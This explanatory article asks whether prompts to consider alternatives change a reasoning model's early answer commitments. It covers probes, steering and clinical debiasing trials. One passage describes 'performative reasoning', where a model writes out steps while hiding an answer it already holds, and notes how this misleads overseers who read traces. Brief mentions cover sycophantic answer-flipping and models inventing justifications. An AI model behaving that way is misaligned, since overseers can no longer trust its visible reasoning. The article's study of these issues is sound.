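# Do Prompts to Consider Alternatives Change a Reasoning Model's Early Commitments?

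## What would it mean for a prompt to change a model's early commitment?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Yet researchers can often predict the answer early in the trace. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would call an external tool from its internal state before it had written any reasoning. Doctors have been advised for decades to consider the alternatives before settling on an answer, and trials have tested this advice on them. Users and developers now put the same advice into prompts. It may change the answer the model was already forming, or it may only make the model write more before giving the same answer.

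A case from medical education illustrates the question. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave medical students a written vignette about a 45-year-old lawyer with persistent pain in the upper abdomen. Early in the vignette, students read that he had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago and that the disease has not been checked recently. The rest of the case points to the correct diagnosis, cirrhosis of the liver. He drinks heavily, he has spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, his liver has an irregular surface and his liver tests are abnormal. The old cancer is a salient distracting feature, a striking detail that points to a wrong diagnosis, in this case recurrent prostate cancer.

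Suppose a reasoning model reads this vignette and, before it has written anything, its most likely answer is recurrent prostate cancer. The prompt ends with a consider-the-alternative instruction, which is any request to name, weigh or argue for other answers before settling on one. The model writes a page discussing cirrhosis, an ulcer and stomach cancer, then gives a diagnosis. Whatever the diagnosis is, a reader cannot tell from the page alone whether the instruction affected the model's initial leaning.

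Such cases do mislead models. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, gave ChatGPT 4.0 vignettes of this kind. It was right on 58 percent of them without a distracting feature, 34 percent with one at the end and 25 percent with one at the beginning. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, had six newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge the urgency of emergency patients as a conversation with a nurse unfolded. The opening complaint determined their judgments, and deleting later parts of the conversation made almost no difference.

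### Reading an answer before the model gives it

A language model passes each token, which is a word or piece of a word, through many layers of computation. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a token. Activations carry what the model has computed so far, including results that have not appeared in the text.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from those numbers. To build one, researchers record activations at a given point in many runs, label each run with the model's final answer, and fit the classifier to predict the label. If it predicts the label well on new runs, the final answer could already be read from the activations at that point.

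Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to see whether its behavior changes. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a direction by taking the average activation from runs that ended in a tool call and subtracting the average from runs that did not. They then added a multiple of this direction as the model ran. If the model acts differently with the direction added, the direction has some influence on the action.

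In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced early answers by cutting off the reasoning trace after a chosen sentence, marking the reasoning as finished and adding a phrase that calls for a final answer. The model then completed the text with the answer it would give if it had to stop there. Cutting the trace before the first sentence gives the model's answer with no reasoning.

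An early commitment, as the term is used here, is an internal state, present before or early in the trace, that predicts the final answer and helps to cause it. A successful probe is not enough to establish one, because a probe can read information from a model without showing that the model uses it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) gives an example. In a small model doing addition, probes could read the carry (the 1 that moves to the next column). But when Dalton replaced the relevant activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry, the model never produced the answer that the swap should have led to, in 64 attempts. Dalton allows that the swap may have missed the right place, so the model may still use the carry, but the probe's success does not show that it does.

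Under that definition, an early commitment can be right or wrong. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that models settle on both right and wrong answers before stating them, so the signal predicts what a model will say, not whether it is true. An instruction that weakened every early commitment would therefore also weaken commitments to right answers.

### Why borrow a term from medicine?

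Al Essa and colleagues define premature closure as accepting a diagnosis early and then giving less consideration to the alternatives. Anchoring is the influence of an early number, cue or hypothesis on a later judgment. In the lawyer's case, anchoring is the old cancer's continued influence on the diagnosis as the liver findings come in, and premature closure is the failure to consider cirrhosis properly once "cancer" has been accepted. The two usually occur together. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred HIV from two of a patient's drugs, fixed on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, and missed a relapsed lymphoma.

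Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, use the medical term differently, to mean that a model answers when it lacks the information to answer safely. They removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and found that models still picked one of the remaining options about 70 percent of the time instead of abstaining. The lawyer's vignette, however, contains all the evidence a good doctor needs, and the problem is how that evidence is used after the first impression.

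The term "anchoring" is worth borrowing because medicine has long studied this pattern and a remedy for it. Anchoring also seems to carry over to models better than most human biases do. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models for six biases and found that only anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans.

Still, the analogy is loose in ways that affect how to run a test. Al Essa and colleagues told their students to imagine a busy emergency room and to work as fast as possible. Students who encountered the distracting feature at the start spent less time per word on the case, 0.44 seconds against 0.49 without it, and the researchers took this as a direct sign of premature closure. A model doesn't get tired or have a shift to finish. It can commit at once and then write for pages, so a long trace is not evidence that it kept an open mind, though a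 long pause by a student might be.

Models also have a great advantage over students as subjects, because a researcher can give a model the same vignette hundreds of times, each time from a blank start, with and without the instruction, and can cut each trace at any useful point. Al Essa and colleagues could show each student a given case only once, because a student would remember it. Schmidt and colleagues already relied on repeated runs, since ChatGPT does not always return the same answer to the same prompt. Because answers vary, an early commitment is usually a matter of degree. If a model ends at prostate cancer in 80 runs out of 100 and an instruction brings this down to 60, the instruction has had an effect even if any single trace looks the same as before.

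### Four things the instruction could do

The instruction may change the early state itself. A model forced to answer before any reasoning will then say cirrhosis, or say it more often than it did without the instruction. The final diagnosis changes too, and the trace probably favors cirrhosis from the beginning. But the trace is weak evidence, because a model that already leans toward cirrhosis can still start with the cancer and write as if it were changing its mind. An instruction given after the model has answered cannot change the commitment behind that answer and can only affect what happens next.

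Alternatively, the prompt may leave the early commitment unchanged but lead the model to overturn it later. The forced answer at the start is still prostate cancer, but later in the trace, perhaps when the model considers the irregular liver, the answer switches to cirrhosis and stays there. Traces sometimes follow this pattern without any special instruction. Scalena and colleagues found that an open model, gpt-oss-20b, often held a confident interim answer to a mathematics problem and then replaced it. Traces with such revisions were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). Real revision takes up text, so length alone doesn't show that a trace is padded.

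A prompt may also lengthen the trace without changing the answer. For example, forced answers at the start, middle and end might all be prostate cancer, even though the trace lists cirrhosis and gives a reason to reject it. *MedEinst* (2026), a benchmark of misleading diagnostic cases, reports that advanced models such as GPT-5 sometimes justified a wrong diagnosis by inventing mechanisms to explain contradictory findings. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered a model away from calling a weather tool for Quintana Roo. The model wrote a much longer trace, considering whether the place was a city or a state, but then made the same call it had made without steering.

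In such a case, anyone who oversees models by reading their traces would see more alternatives and more apparent care, and might trust the answer more even though nothing behind it had changed. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "performative reasoning" for when a model keeps writing out steps without disclosing an answer it is already confident in. An instruction that produced more of this would make oversight worse while seeming to improve it.

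The remaining possibility is that the model changes its answer for no good reason. For example, a model that had correctly settled on cirrhosis might read the instruction as a hint that it was wrong and switch to another diagnosis. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates unsupported yielding, where a model drops a right answer under pushback that contains no new information, from rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. A request to consider alternatives does not fit neatly into either category, because it supplies no evidence but the vignette may contain evidence that the model has not used. A justified change has to draw on that unused evidence.

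Bare challenges can cause many unjustified changes. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" reduced one model's correct answers from 133 to 67 out of 200, while another's rose from 169 to 174, with seven wrong answers corrected and two right ones lost. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that on short factual questions, empty challenges turned right answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones. From outside, an unjustified change looks like a new answer with no finding from the case to support it. The reasoning trace may also disagree with the answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes models whose reasoning stayed correct under repeated pressure while the final answer went wrong.

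### Counting what the instruction gains and loses

Since an instruction can repair some answers and break others, its effect on accuracy depends on how many of each there were to begin with. Let *a* be the share of answers that were right before the instruction. The correction rate *c* is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate *h* is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. Corrections can only come from the wrong answers, which make up 1 − *a* of the total, and harm can only come from the right ones. Hence

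change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*.

This is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of cases scored before and after. If *a* = 0.70, *c* = 0.20 and *h* = 0.10, then 30 of 100 cases start out wrong and the instruction corrects a fifth of them, a gain of 6 points. The other 70 start out right and the instruction makes a tenth of them wrong, a loss of 7 points. Accuracy falls by 1 point, even though 13 answers have changed between right and wrong and the traces presumably contain a lot of reconsideration.

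The instruction in this example corrects wrong answers at twice the rate at which it breaks right ones, yet it still lowers accuracy. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that an instruction breaks even when the correction rate *c* equals the harm rate *h* multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's initial accuracy. The multiplier is 3 at 75 percent initial accuracy and 19 at 95 percent. An instruction will therefore lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 95 percent if it breaks more than one in nineteen right answers, even if it corrects every wrong one.

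Real results resemble the invented ones. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B revise its answers to 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions. It corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones, a net loss of 1.1 points, even though its correction rate was 35 percent and its harm rate only 5.4 percent. Studies that report only accuracy before and after revision don't show these separate counts. Reitich revisits a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 fell from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. GPT-4 could have corrected none of its errors and spoiled 8 right answers, or corrected all 9 errors and spoiled 17 right answers.

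Some of the change in a model's answers would have happened without the prompt, because answers vary from run to run. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each prompted condition with a fresh set of unprompted answers from the same model to the same questions. A stricter comparison would add neutral filler text as long as the instruction, in case the extra length matters more than the instruction's content.

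Even accurate correction rates with and without the instruction don't show whether it changed the model's early commitment. A switch from prostate cancer to cirrhosis counts as one correction whether the model leaned towards cirrhosis before writing its first word or reached it only in the last paragraph. Telling these cases apart requires forcing an answer at the start of the reasoning trace, both with the instruction and without it.

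## Did asking clinicians to consider alternatives make their diagnoses more accurate?

Asking clinicians to consider alternatives made their diagnoses slightly more accurate on average, mostly on difficult written cases. The advice helped in some trials and made no measurable difference in others, and in one trial students abandoned more right diagnoses than wrong ones. The tasks also differed greatly between trials.

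Some researchers taught clinicians about cognitive biases, usually in a lecture or workshop, hoping that doctors who knew about anchoring would notice it in their own thinking. Others gave them a cognitive forcing rule, a fixed question to ask in every case, such as what the worst possible explanation would be. Checklists put prompts like these on paper or a screen, though some list specific diseases instead. In guided reflection, the doctor lists the evidence for and against a first diagnosis and its alternatives, then decides again. The lightest intervention is an instruction to slow down or take another look. These categories overlap, since a forcing rule becomes a checklist once people have to work through it item by item on a computer.

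In studying early commitments, an intervention's timing matters more than its label. A lecture or rule given before the case could change the first diagnosis, while guided reflection can only overturn it afterwards.

### Guided reflection, step by step

*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* (Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues, 2022) describes a full version of the procedure. A doctor could apply it to the lawyer with upper abdominal pain, whose old prostate cancer distracts from his cirrhosis. She reads the case and writes down her first diagnosis, say recurrent prostate cancer. She then rereads the case and makes three lists. The first is for findings that support the diagnosis, such as the cancer history and the lack of recent checks. The second is for findings against it, such as the spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, which prostate cancer doesn't explain. The third is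 for missing findings that she would expect if the diagnosis were right. Prostate cancer often spreads to bone, so she would list bone pain here if the case doesn't mention it.

Next she writes down an alternative, cirrhosis, and makes the same three lists for it. The heavy drinking, the blood vessels and the abnormal liver tests all support it. She might list the liver's irregular surface under both diagnoses, because cancer that has spread to the liver can also make it lumpy. A third candidate, a stomach ulcer, explains the pain but little else. She then ranks the three by likelihood, and the most likely becomes her final diagnosis.

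The procedure makes the doctor look at the spider-shaped vessels while her diagnosis is still recurrent cancer. She might have overlooked them if she had closed the case prematurely. But the procedure doesn't require her to base her ranking on the lists, so she can fill them in carefully and still rank cancer first.

### The pooled results

Lambe and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of such interventions in 2016. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) reports that guided reflection was the most consistently successful approach in that review, across five studies. The 28 studies measured success in many different ways, and most of their participants were early in their careers.

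In *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) reviewed 44 studies of interventions such as workshops, checklists and feedback, involving 4,380 medical professionals. They found a pooled benefit of 0.38 for guided reflection (95 percent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). They did not pool results for the other interventions because those studies had methodological problems. Their search ended with studies from 2016, so it could not include the later Lambe trial, whose title reports a null result.

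A later meta-analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022), found a smaller effect. It covered 29 studies with 2,732 participants and included only tools meant to help with the case at hand, not those meant mainly for teaching. The results varied a good deal. I², roughly the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain, was 70 percent. It fell to 38 percent when the researchers removed three studies that had trained participants with the tool beforehand. The remaining studies gave an effect (Hedges' g) of 0.20, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.29.

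Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, with a slight correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.20 means the average clinician with the tool scores higher than about 58 percent of clinicians without it, compared with 50 percent if the tool had no effect.

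The number of extra correct diagnoses an effect size represents depends on the spread of scores. In the trial by Lambe and colleagues, students' scores had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so an effect of 0.20 is about 5 points, or one extra correct diagnosis in every twenty cases. An effect of 0.38 would be between 9 and 10 points.

The two pooled figures are compatible, since one covers guided reflection and the other a mixture of tools, and their intervals overlap. Both are net gains, so they don't show how many diagnoses the tools changed from right to wrong. Staal and colleagues also looked for factors associated with larger improvements and found none.

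### What happened to the first diagnosis

Lambe and colleagues did count the changes in each direction. They gave 186 fourth- and fifth-year medical students four written cases, including appendicitis and colon cancer. They randomly assigned some students to write down the first diagnosis that came to mind and the others to list either two or six alternatives in a guided reflection table.

The students who gave only a first impression were right 47 percent of the time. Final diagnoses after reflection were right 42 percent of the time with two alternatives and 41 percent with six. Differences this small could easily arise by chance, but they give no sign of a benefit.

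Students in the reflection groups included the correct diagnosis somewhere in the table in 70 to 72 percent of cases. The researchers point out that this is partly because they had more guesses. Even so, in nearly three out of ten cases, a student listed the correct diagnosis but chose a different one.

Students kept their original diagnosis in 83 percent of cases. Of the 70 diagnoses they changed, 30 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. A little under half of first diagnoses were right, so students corrected about 13 percent of their wrong diagnoses and changed about 20 percent of their right ones to wrong ones. Asking for more alternatives didn't clearly help or hurt. The group asked for two corrected 16 diagnoses and changed 26 from right to wrong, while the group asked for six did 14 of each. Students asked for six produced only three on average. Their average accuracy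 still fell from 45 to 41 percent, which doesn't quite match the equal number of changes in each direction. Perhaps some students never filled in a final diagnosis.

Lambe and colleagues suggest that novices may reason analytically from the start, so their "first impression" already involved some reflection. They add that the cases were hard but not complex, and earlier studies had found benefits mainly on complex ones. Both points could explain why reflection did not help, but they don't explain very well why students who had written down the right diagnosis did not choose it.

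A dermatology trial had more favorable results. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) showed 61 final-year students in Brazil twelve pictures of skin conditions. Students had 30 seconds to diagnose each one and rate their confidence. The reflection group then spent three and a half minutes listing visual features for and against their answer, then assuming it was wrong and doing the same for two alternatives. The control group spent the same time searching a word puzzle for unrelated medical terms. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis.

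The puzzle controlled for the passing of time, much as length-matched filler would control for the length of a prompt. It also kept the control group from thinking about the picture, so the trial can't separate the effect of the reflection procedure from that of extra thought of any kind.

Final accuracy was 49.7 percent in the group that reflected and 38.4 percent in the group that did a puzzle instead. This 11-point gap overstates the benefit because the reflection group was already ahead at the first answer, 46.0 percent to 40.5. From first answer to last, accuracy rose 3.8 points in the reflection group and fell 2.1 in the puzzle group, a difference of about 6 points. The researchers alternated whole teaching groups between the two conditions instead of randomizing individual students, so the early lead may come from a real difference between the groups.

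Students who reflected got more pictures right, but reflection did not improve their calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Costa Filho and colleagues measured calibration by subtracting the percentage of correct answers from average confidence. Students were overconfident by 15 points after reflection and by 20 points after the puzzle, a difference that chance could explain. On the six harder pictures, they were overconfident by 37 points with reflection and 35 without.

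In *Think Twice*, four groups of physicians diagnosed difficult cases and then reconsidered them. Accuracy rose from 21 to 23 percent among those given no instructions, from 24 to 31 percent among those who looked for evidence supporting their first diagnosis, from 22 to 26 percent among those who looked for contradicting evidence, and from 19 to 25 percent among those who looked for both. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, so these results don't establish that looking for supporting evidence works best. But if the benefit came mainly from challenging the first diagnosis, the physicians who looked only for contradicting evidence should have stood out, and they did not.

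Experience may also matter. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment by Mamede and colleagues in which conscious deliberation made residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. According to the review, it is unclear whether the residents improved because they were less biased or just because they had more time.

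The most encouraging result on anchoring also comes from a study of residents, reported in *From Classroom to Clinic*, a 2025 review of orthopaedic education. The study asked 79 residents to diagnose written cases that included another doctor's suggested diagnosis. They accepted misleading suggestions in 25.9 percent of cases without reflection and 17.6 percent with it. When the suggestion was correct, their accuracy rose from 49.1 to 62.0 percent with reflection. The residents seem to have used the evidence in the case rather than becoming more suspicious of all suggestions, which would have lowered their accuracy when the suggestion was correct.

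### Mnemonics and checklists

Guided reflection takes minutes per case, so a busy doctor might prefer something shorter. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a mnemonic called SLOW. Its letters prompt doctors to ask whether they are sure, what the data lack, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. The researchers wrote ten online cases, each meant to trigger a particular bias, and randomly assigned medical students and doctors to solve them with or without the mnemonic. Those with the mnemonic went through its prompts on screen after each case.

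Participants prompted to consider alternatives got 2.8 cases right on average, against 3.1 in the control group. They took only slightly longer, 1,472 seconds in total against 1,359, a difference that could be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some participants simply clicked through the prompts.

The trial was too small to show whether the mnemonic improved accuracy. Three hundred people began, but only 76 gave usable answers, and the researchers had planned for about 168. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with the mnemonic to 0.45 more. Its width implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 cases. An effect of 0.20 standard deviations, the average in the 2022 meta-analysis, would therefore be only 0.3 of a case, which the trial could not have ruled out.

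O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 doctors and students who thought aloud as they worked through the cases, most of them with the mnemonic. It led many of them to reframe the problem, and the researchers judged that their plans for the patient became safer. Anyone who judged the mnemonic by this spoken reasoning alone would have thought that it worked. However, these were different people from those in the trial, so the two results are not directly comparable.

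Checklists have a mixed record too. In *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues reviewed studies up to February 2022 and found 14 that tested whether a checklist reduced errors. Four of the five before-and-after studies reported a significant improvement, but only two of the six randomized trials did. Clinicians in a before-and-after study get another look at the case or more practice at the task, and either can raise accuracy even if the checklist doesn't help. The TWED mnemonic was associated with higher scores in a study with five cases (18.5 out of 50, compared with 12.5), but with no improvement in a similar study with ten.

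The successful checklists tended to direct clinicians to concrete tasks. Five of the seven studies of checklists with such tasks found fewer errors, compared with four of the ten studies of checklists that addressed clinicians' thinking. (Some checklists did both.) In one of the randomized trials that found a benefit, doctors who used a checklist for reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, corrected 27 percent of their errors, compared with 4 percent without it.

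In a 2020 brief, AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, similarly distinguished checklists with medical content, such as a list of possible diseases, from checklists about the reasoning process, which include questions like "what else can it be?" Most studies of the process kind found no significant effect on accuracy. The brief also describes an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues in which medical students used one kind or the other. Checklists made the students less accurate on easy cases. On difficult cases, a list of possible diagnoses improved accuracy, but a general debiasing checklist did not.

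A list of diseases can help because it may contain the answer. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) separated this effect from the effect of being asked to think of alternatives. Ninety medical students in Berlin each examined six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 diagnostic tests on a computer. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group had to write down every diagnosis they considered, from the patient's first complaint onward, and rank them at the end. The remaining students got the same instruction and a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list contained the right diagnosis for half of their cases, and the researchers warned them that it might not always contain it.

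| What the students had | Correct final diagnoses | Average confidence (10–100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt or list | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to write down alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Prompt and a list without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| Prompt and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

Telling clinicians to write down alternatives, without giving them a list, is the closest match to what people put in prompts for models. Kämmer and colleagues estimated that this instruction raised accuracy by 4 points after adjusting for case difficulty, with an interval from a loss of 5 to a gain of 14. A list that included the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 23 points after the same adjustment. A list that left it out may have lowered accuracy slightly, but the estimate is also compatible with no harm.

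In everyday use, nobody knows beforehand whether the list contains the patient's disease. On the unadjusted figures, a list raised accuracy by 26 points when it did and lowered it by 6 when it didn't, so the gains and losses would balance if the list held the right diagnosis for about one patient in five. A good list for a common complaint should easily exceed that. The effect on confidence is more worrying, because students with an incomplete list took the longest and were the least accurate, yet after adjustment they were about 10 points more confident than the control group.

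As in the reflection trial, many students thought of the right answer but did not choose it. With the prompt alone, 69 percent of their own lists contained the correct diagnosis, but only 53 percent of their final diagnoses were correct. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (2026) reports a much larger data set that fits this pattern, covering 12,400 virtual cases completed by 1,066 medical students. Students' scores for listing possible diagnoses were 12 percent higher in the cases they got right than in those they got wrong, while their scores for ordering tests were 51 percent higher. These are correlations, and easier cases may have raised every score, but a poor list of alternatives does not seem to be the main difference between the misdiagnosed cases and the others.

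### Can clinicians learn the habit?

Clinicians would not need a reminder in every case if they could learn to consider alternatives by themselves. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concluded that teaching people to recognize biases does not reduce errors. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, calls the research mixed but sees a tendency towards benefit across a variety of outcome measures. The variety of measures may explain much of the disagreement, because a course can improve what students know about biases without improving their diagnoses. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis*, a 2026 review for veterinary teachers, recommends discussing biases explicitly with students, yet says that many current debiasing methods have little or no positive effect on diagnostic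 accuracy.

Kuhn and colleagues tried to teach the reflection procedure itself. They had general practice residents study three worked examples and then explain the method on video to an imaginary fellow student. A control group only diagnosed cases. One to three weeks later, 56 residents returned and diagnosed four new cases while thinking aloud, with no reminder to reflect.

The residents seem to have understood the lesson, since they described the procedure perfectly in 11 of the 17 videos that recorded properly. But on the new cases, the trained residents behaved much like the control group. Contrary evidence, missing findings and alternative diagnoses made up 31 percent of the ideas they voiced, compared with 29 percent in the control group, and they took slightly less time. Their accuracy score was 0.59 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for the control group, which is not a significant difference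 in a sample this small.

Kuhn and colleagues think the residents may have been reflecting already, since thinking aloud about hard cases encourages reflection. If so, the control group was reflecting too, which would make a benefit harder to detect. It is also possible that people who can recite a procedure don't use it unless asked.

### From written cases to patients

Almost all of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases. A vignette gives the doctor the relevant findings, whereas a doctor with a patient has to decide what to ask and examine. In a clinic, an early diagnosis can therefore stop the doctor from collecting the finding that would have overturned it. The Berlin experiment did let students choose their tests, and neither the prompt nor the lists changed how many they ordered.

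Researchers also tend to pick difficult cases, because easy ones leave no room for improvement. Participants in these trials were often wrong more than half the time. In ordinary practice more first diagnoses are right, so reconsidering is more likely to lower accuracy overall, as the poorer results with checklists on easy cases suggest.

Experts disagree about whether doctors should use these tools. In 2022, Staal and colleagues called the improvement small but clinically important and said that hospitals could use the tools routinely, though they asked for larger evaluations in practice. Two years earlier, AHRQ had judged that diagnostic checklists were not ready for clinical use. It warned that controlled settings may exaggerate even the modest benefits, and that hardly anyone had studied harms such as time pressure and overdiagnosis. The 2022 result strengthens the case for an average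 benefit on test cases but does not address possible harms in clinical practice.

A few studies involve real patients. Al-Khafaji and colleagues include a retrospective study of a checklist for abdominal pain, in which 94.8 percent of diagnoses were correct with the checklist and 82 percent without it. The checklist wasn't assigned at random, so the doctors who used it, or their patients, may have differed in other ways. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* mentions hospital doctors who reviewed their patients' readmissions with a guided reflection tool. They changed how they planned discharges, and readmissions within 30 days fell and stayed lower, which benefited patients but isn't evidence that diagnosis improved.

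Reviews from the past two years show that practical evidence is still limited. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (2025) identified 38 biases and shortcuts in surgery but only two studies with a strategy against them, and rated the evidence as low quality. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* (2026) reports that an earlier review in nursing found 77 studies of bias, five of which tested an intervention.

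*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) proposes matching the remedy to the bias. For anchoring, it suggests delaying the final decision or making the doctor consider several hypotheses at the outset. For confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence that fits one's current view, it suggests deliberately searching for contrary evidence. The trials so far offer little support for this proposal, though it is plausible. The students in Berlin, who had to write down several hypotheses from the start, gained 4 points, but that estimate is uncertain. In *Think Twice*, physicians who searched for contrary evidence did not clearly gain more than those who just looked again.

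## Why did some clinical interventions work and others fail?

The advice to consider alternatives rests on a theory about how an anchor affects memory. When people are asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks, they test whether it might cost exactly that, which brings to mind thoughts that fit the figure, such as the price of a Mercedes. Those thoughts are still the easiest to recall when people go on to estimate the average price, so their estimates end up near 40,000. Mussweiler and Strack (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, call this selective accessibility. On this theory, recalling knowledge that disagrees with the anchor should weaken its effect. A warning about anchors supplies no such knowledge, and earlier experiments had found that neither warnings nor a prize for the best estimate reduced the effect.

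The researchers tested the remedy on 60 car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett, asked whether a dent was worth repairing, and said he thought the car should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. He told half of the experts that a friend thought this price was too high (or too low), and asked them for arguments against the price. Then he asked every expert for an estimate of the car's value.

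Without the extra question, experts who heard the high price valued the car at 3,563 marks on average and those who heard the low price at 2,520, a gap of 1,043. With the question, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347.

A smaller gap between the groups doesn't mean better estimates, though. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Counterarguments moved the low group's estimates toward this range but moved the high group's from inside it to just below it. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that considering the opposite can make an accurate judgment less accurate when the suspected bias isn't there.

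Politeness could also explain the result. A mechanic might hesitate to tell a customer that his car is worth far less than he thinks, but feel free to say so when asked what is wrong with the price. To rule this out, the researchers told 31 students in a second experiment that the anchors were random. For example, the students compared Chancellor Helmut Kohl's chance of winning the next German election with 20 or 80 percent, then estimated it. Some first listed arguments that he would win, and others listed arguments that he would not.

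The arguments moved the estimates in the direction they pointed. But the gap between students with high and low anchors did not change reliably, so the arguments seem to have added a second influence while leaving the first in place. (With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction.)

Something similar could happen with a model. An instruction might make the model more likely to answer cirrhosis in every version of the lawyer's case, including one that never mentions his prostate cancer. Accuracy on the misleading version would then rise even if the mention of cancer influenced the model as much as before. To find out whether the instruction had weakened this anchor, a researcher would also have to test it on the version without the cancer.

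Chapman and Johnson (1999) examined such a prompt more closely in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*. Before setting a rent for each apartment, 24 students compared it with a very good or very bad one, the anchor, and named the feature on which the two were most similar, most different or somewhere in between. Asking for the most different feature cut the anchor's effect to about a quarter of its size in the in-between group. Asking for the most similar feature made no clear difference, presumably because people attend to similarities anyway.

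Students had to open boxes on a screen to read about each feature, so the researchers could record where they looked. Those who had to find a difference spent longer on the features that differed from the anchor but did not take in more information overall, so the prompt worked by redirecting their attention. If prompts can work on models in the same way, an effective one need not produce a longer reasoning trace.

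Another experiment found the same effect with numerical estimates. Students estimated the chance that the United States would send troops to the former Yugoslavia, after comparing it with an anchor of either 30 or 70 percent. Estimates for the two anchors differed by 24 percentage points when students gave no reasons, 17 when they gave reasons that agreed with the anchor, and 6 when they gave reasons against it.

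These prompts had an advantage over most of the medical ones because they told people exactly what to argue against. The mechanics also had years of experience to draw on for their arguments. A medical student told to "consider alternatives" has to think of the alternative and know what evidence would support it.

### Do misled students read less or more?

A distracting feature could lead a clinician to a wrong diagnosis through premature closure, or by making them weigh competing hypotheses for longer before choosing the wrong one. Al Essa and colleagues tested these explanations against each other by measuring reading time, which premature closure should shorten and competition between hypotheses should lengthen.

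The 58 students were in their fourth year of medical school in the United Arab Emirates. Each diagnosed 12 vignettes: four without a distracting feature, four with one at the beginning and four with one at the end. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and students moved on when they were ready. Two experts scored each diagnosis as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0).

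| Average per case | No distracting feature | Feature at the beginning | Feature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Errors that matched the feature | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reading time, seconds per word | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |

The feature lowered accuracy in either position, and errors that matched it more than doubled. The paper's text gives this increase as around 60 percent, which doesn't match its table. Reading time fell reliably only when the feature came first. It did not rise in either condition, so the students showed no sign of weighing competing hypotheses at length.

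When the feature appeared early, reading time fell most, in relative terms, on the physical examination screen, from 0.486 to 0.410 seconds per word. In the lawyer's case, that screen contains the spider-shaped blood vessels and the irregular liver. Students who already had cancer in mind may have hurried past the best evidence for cirrhosis.

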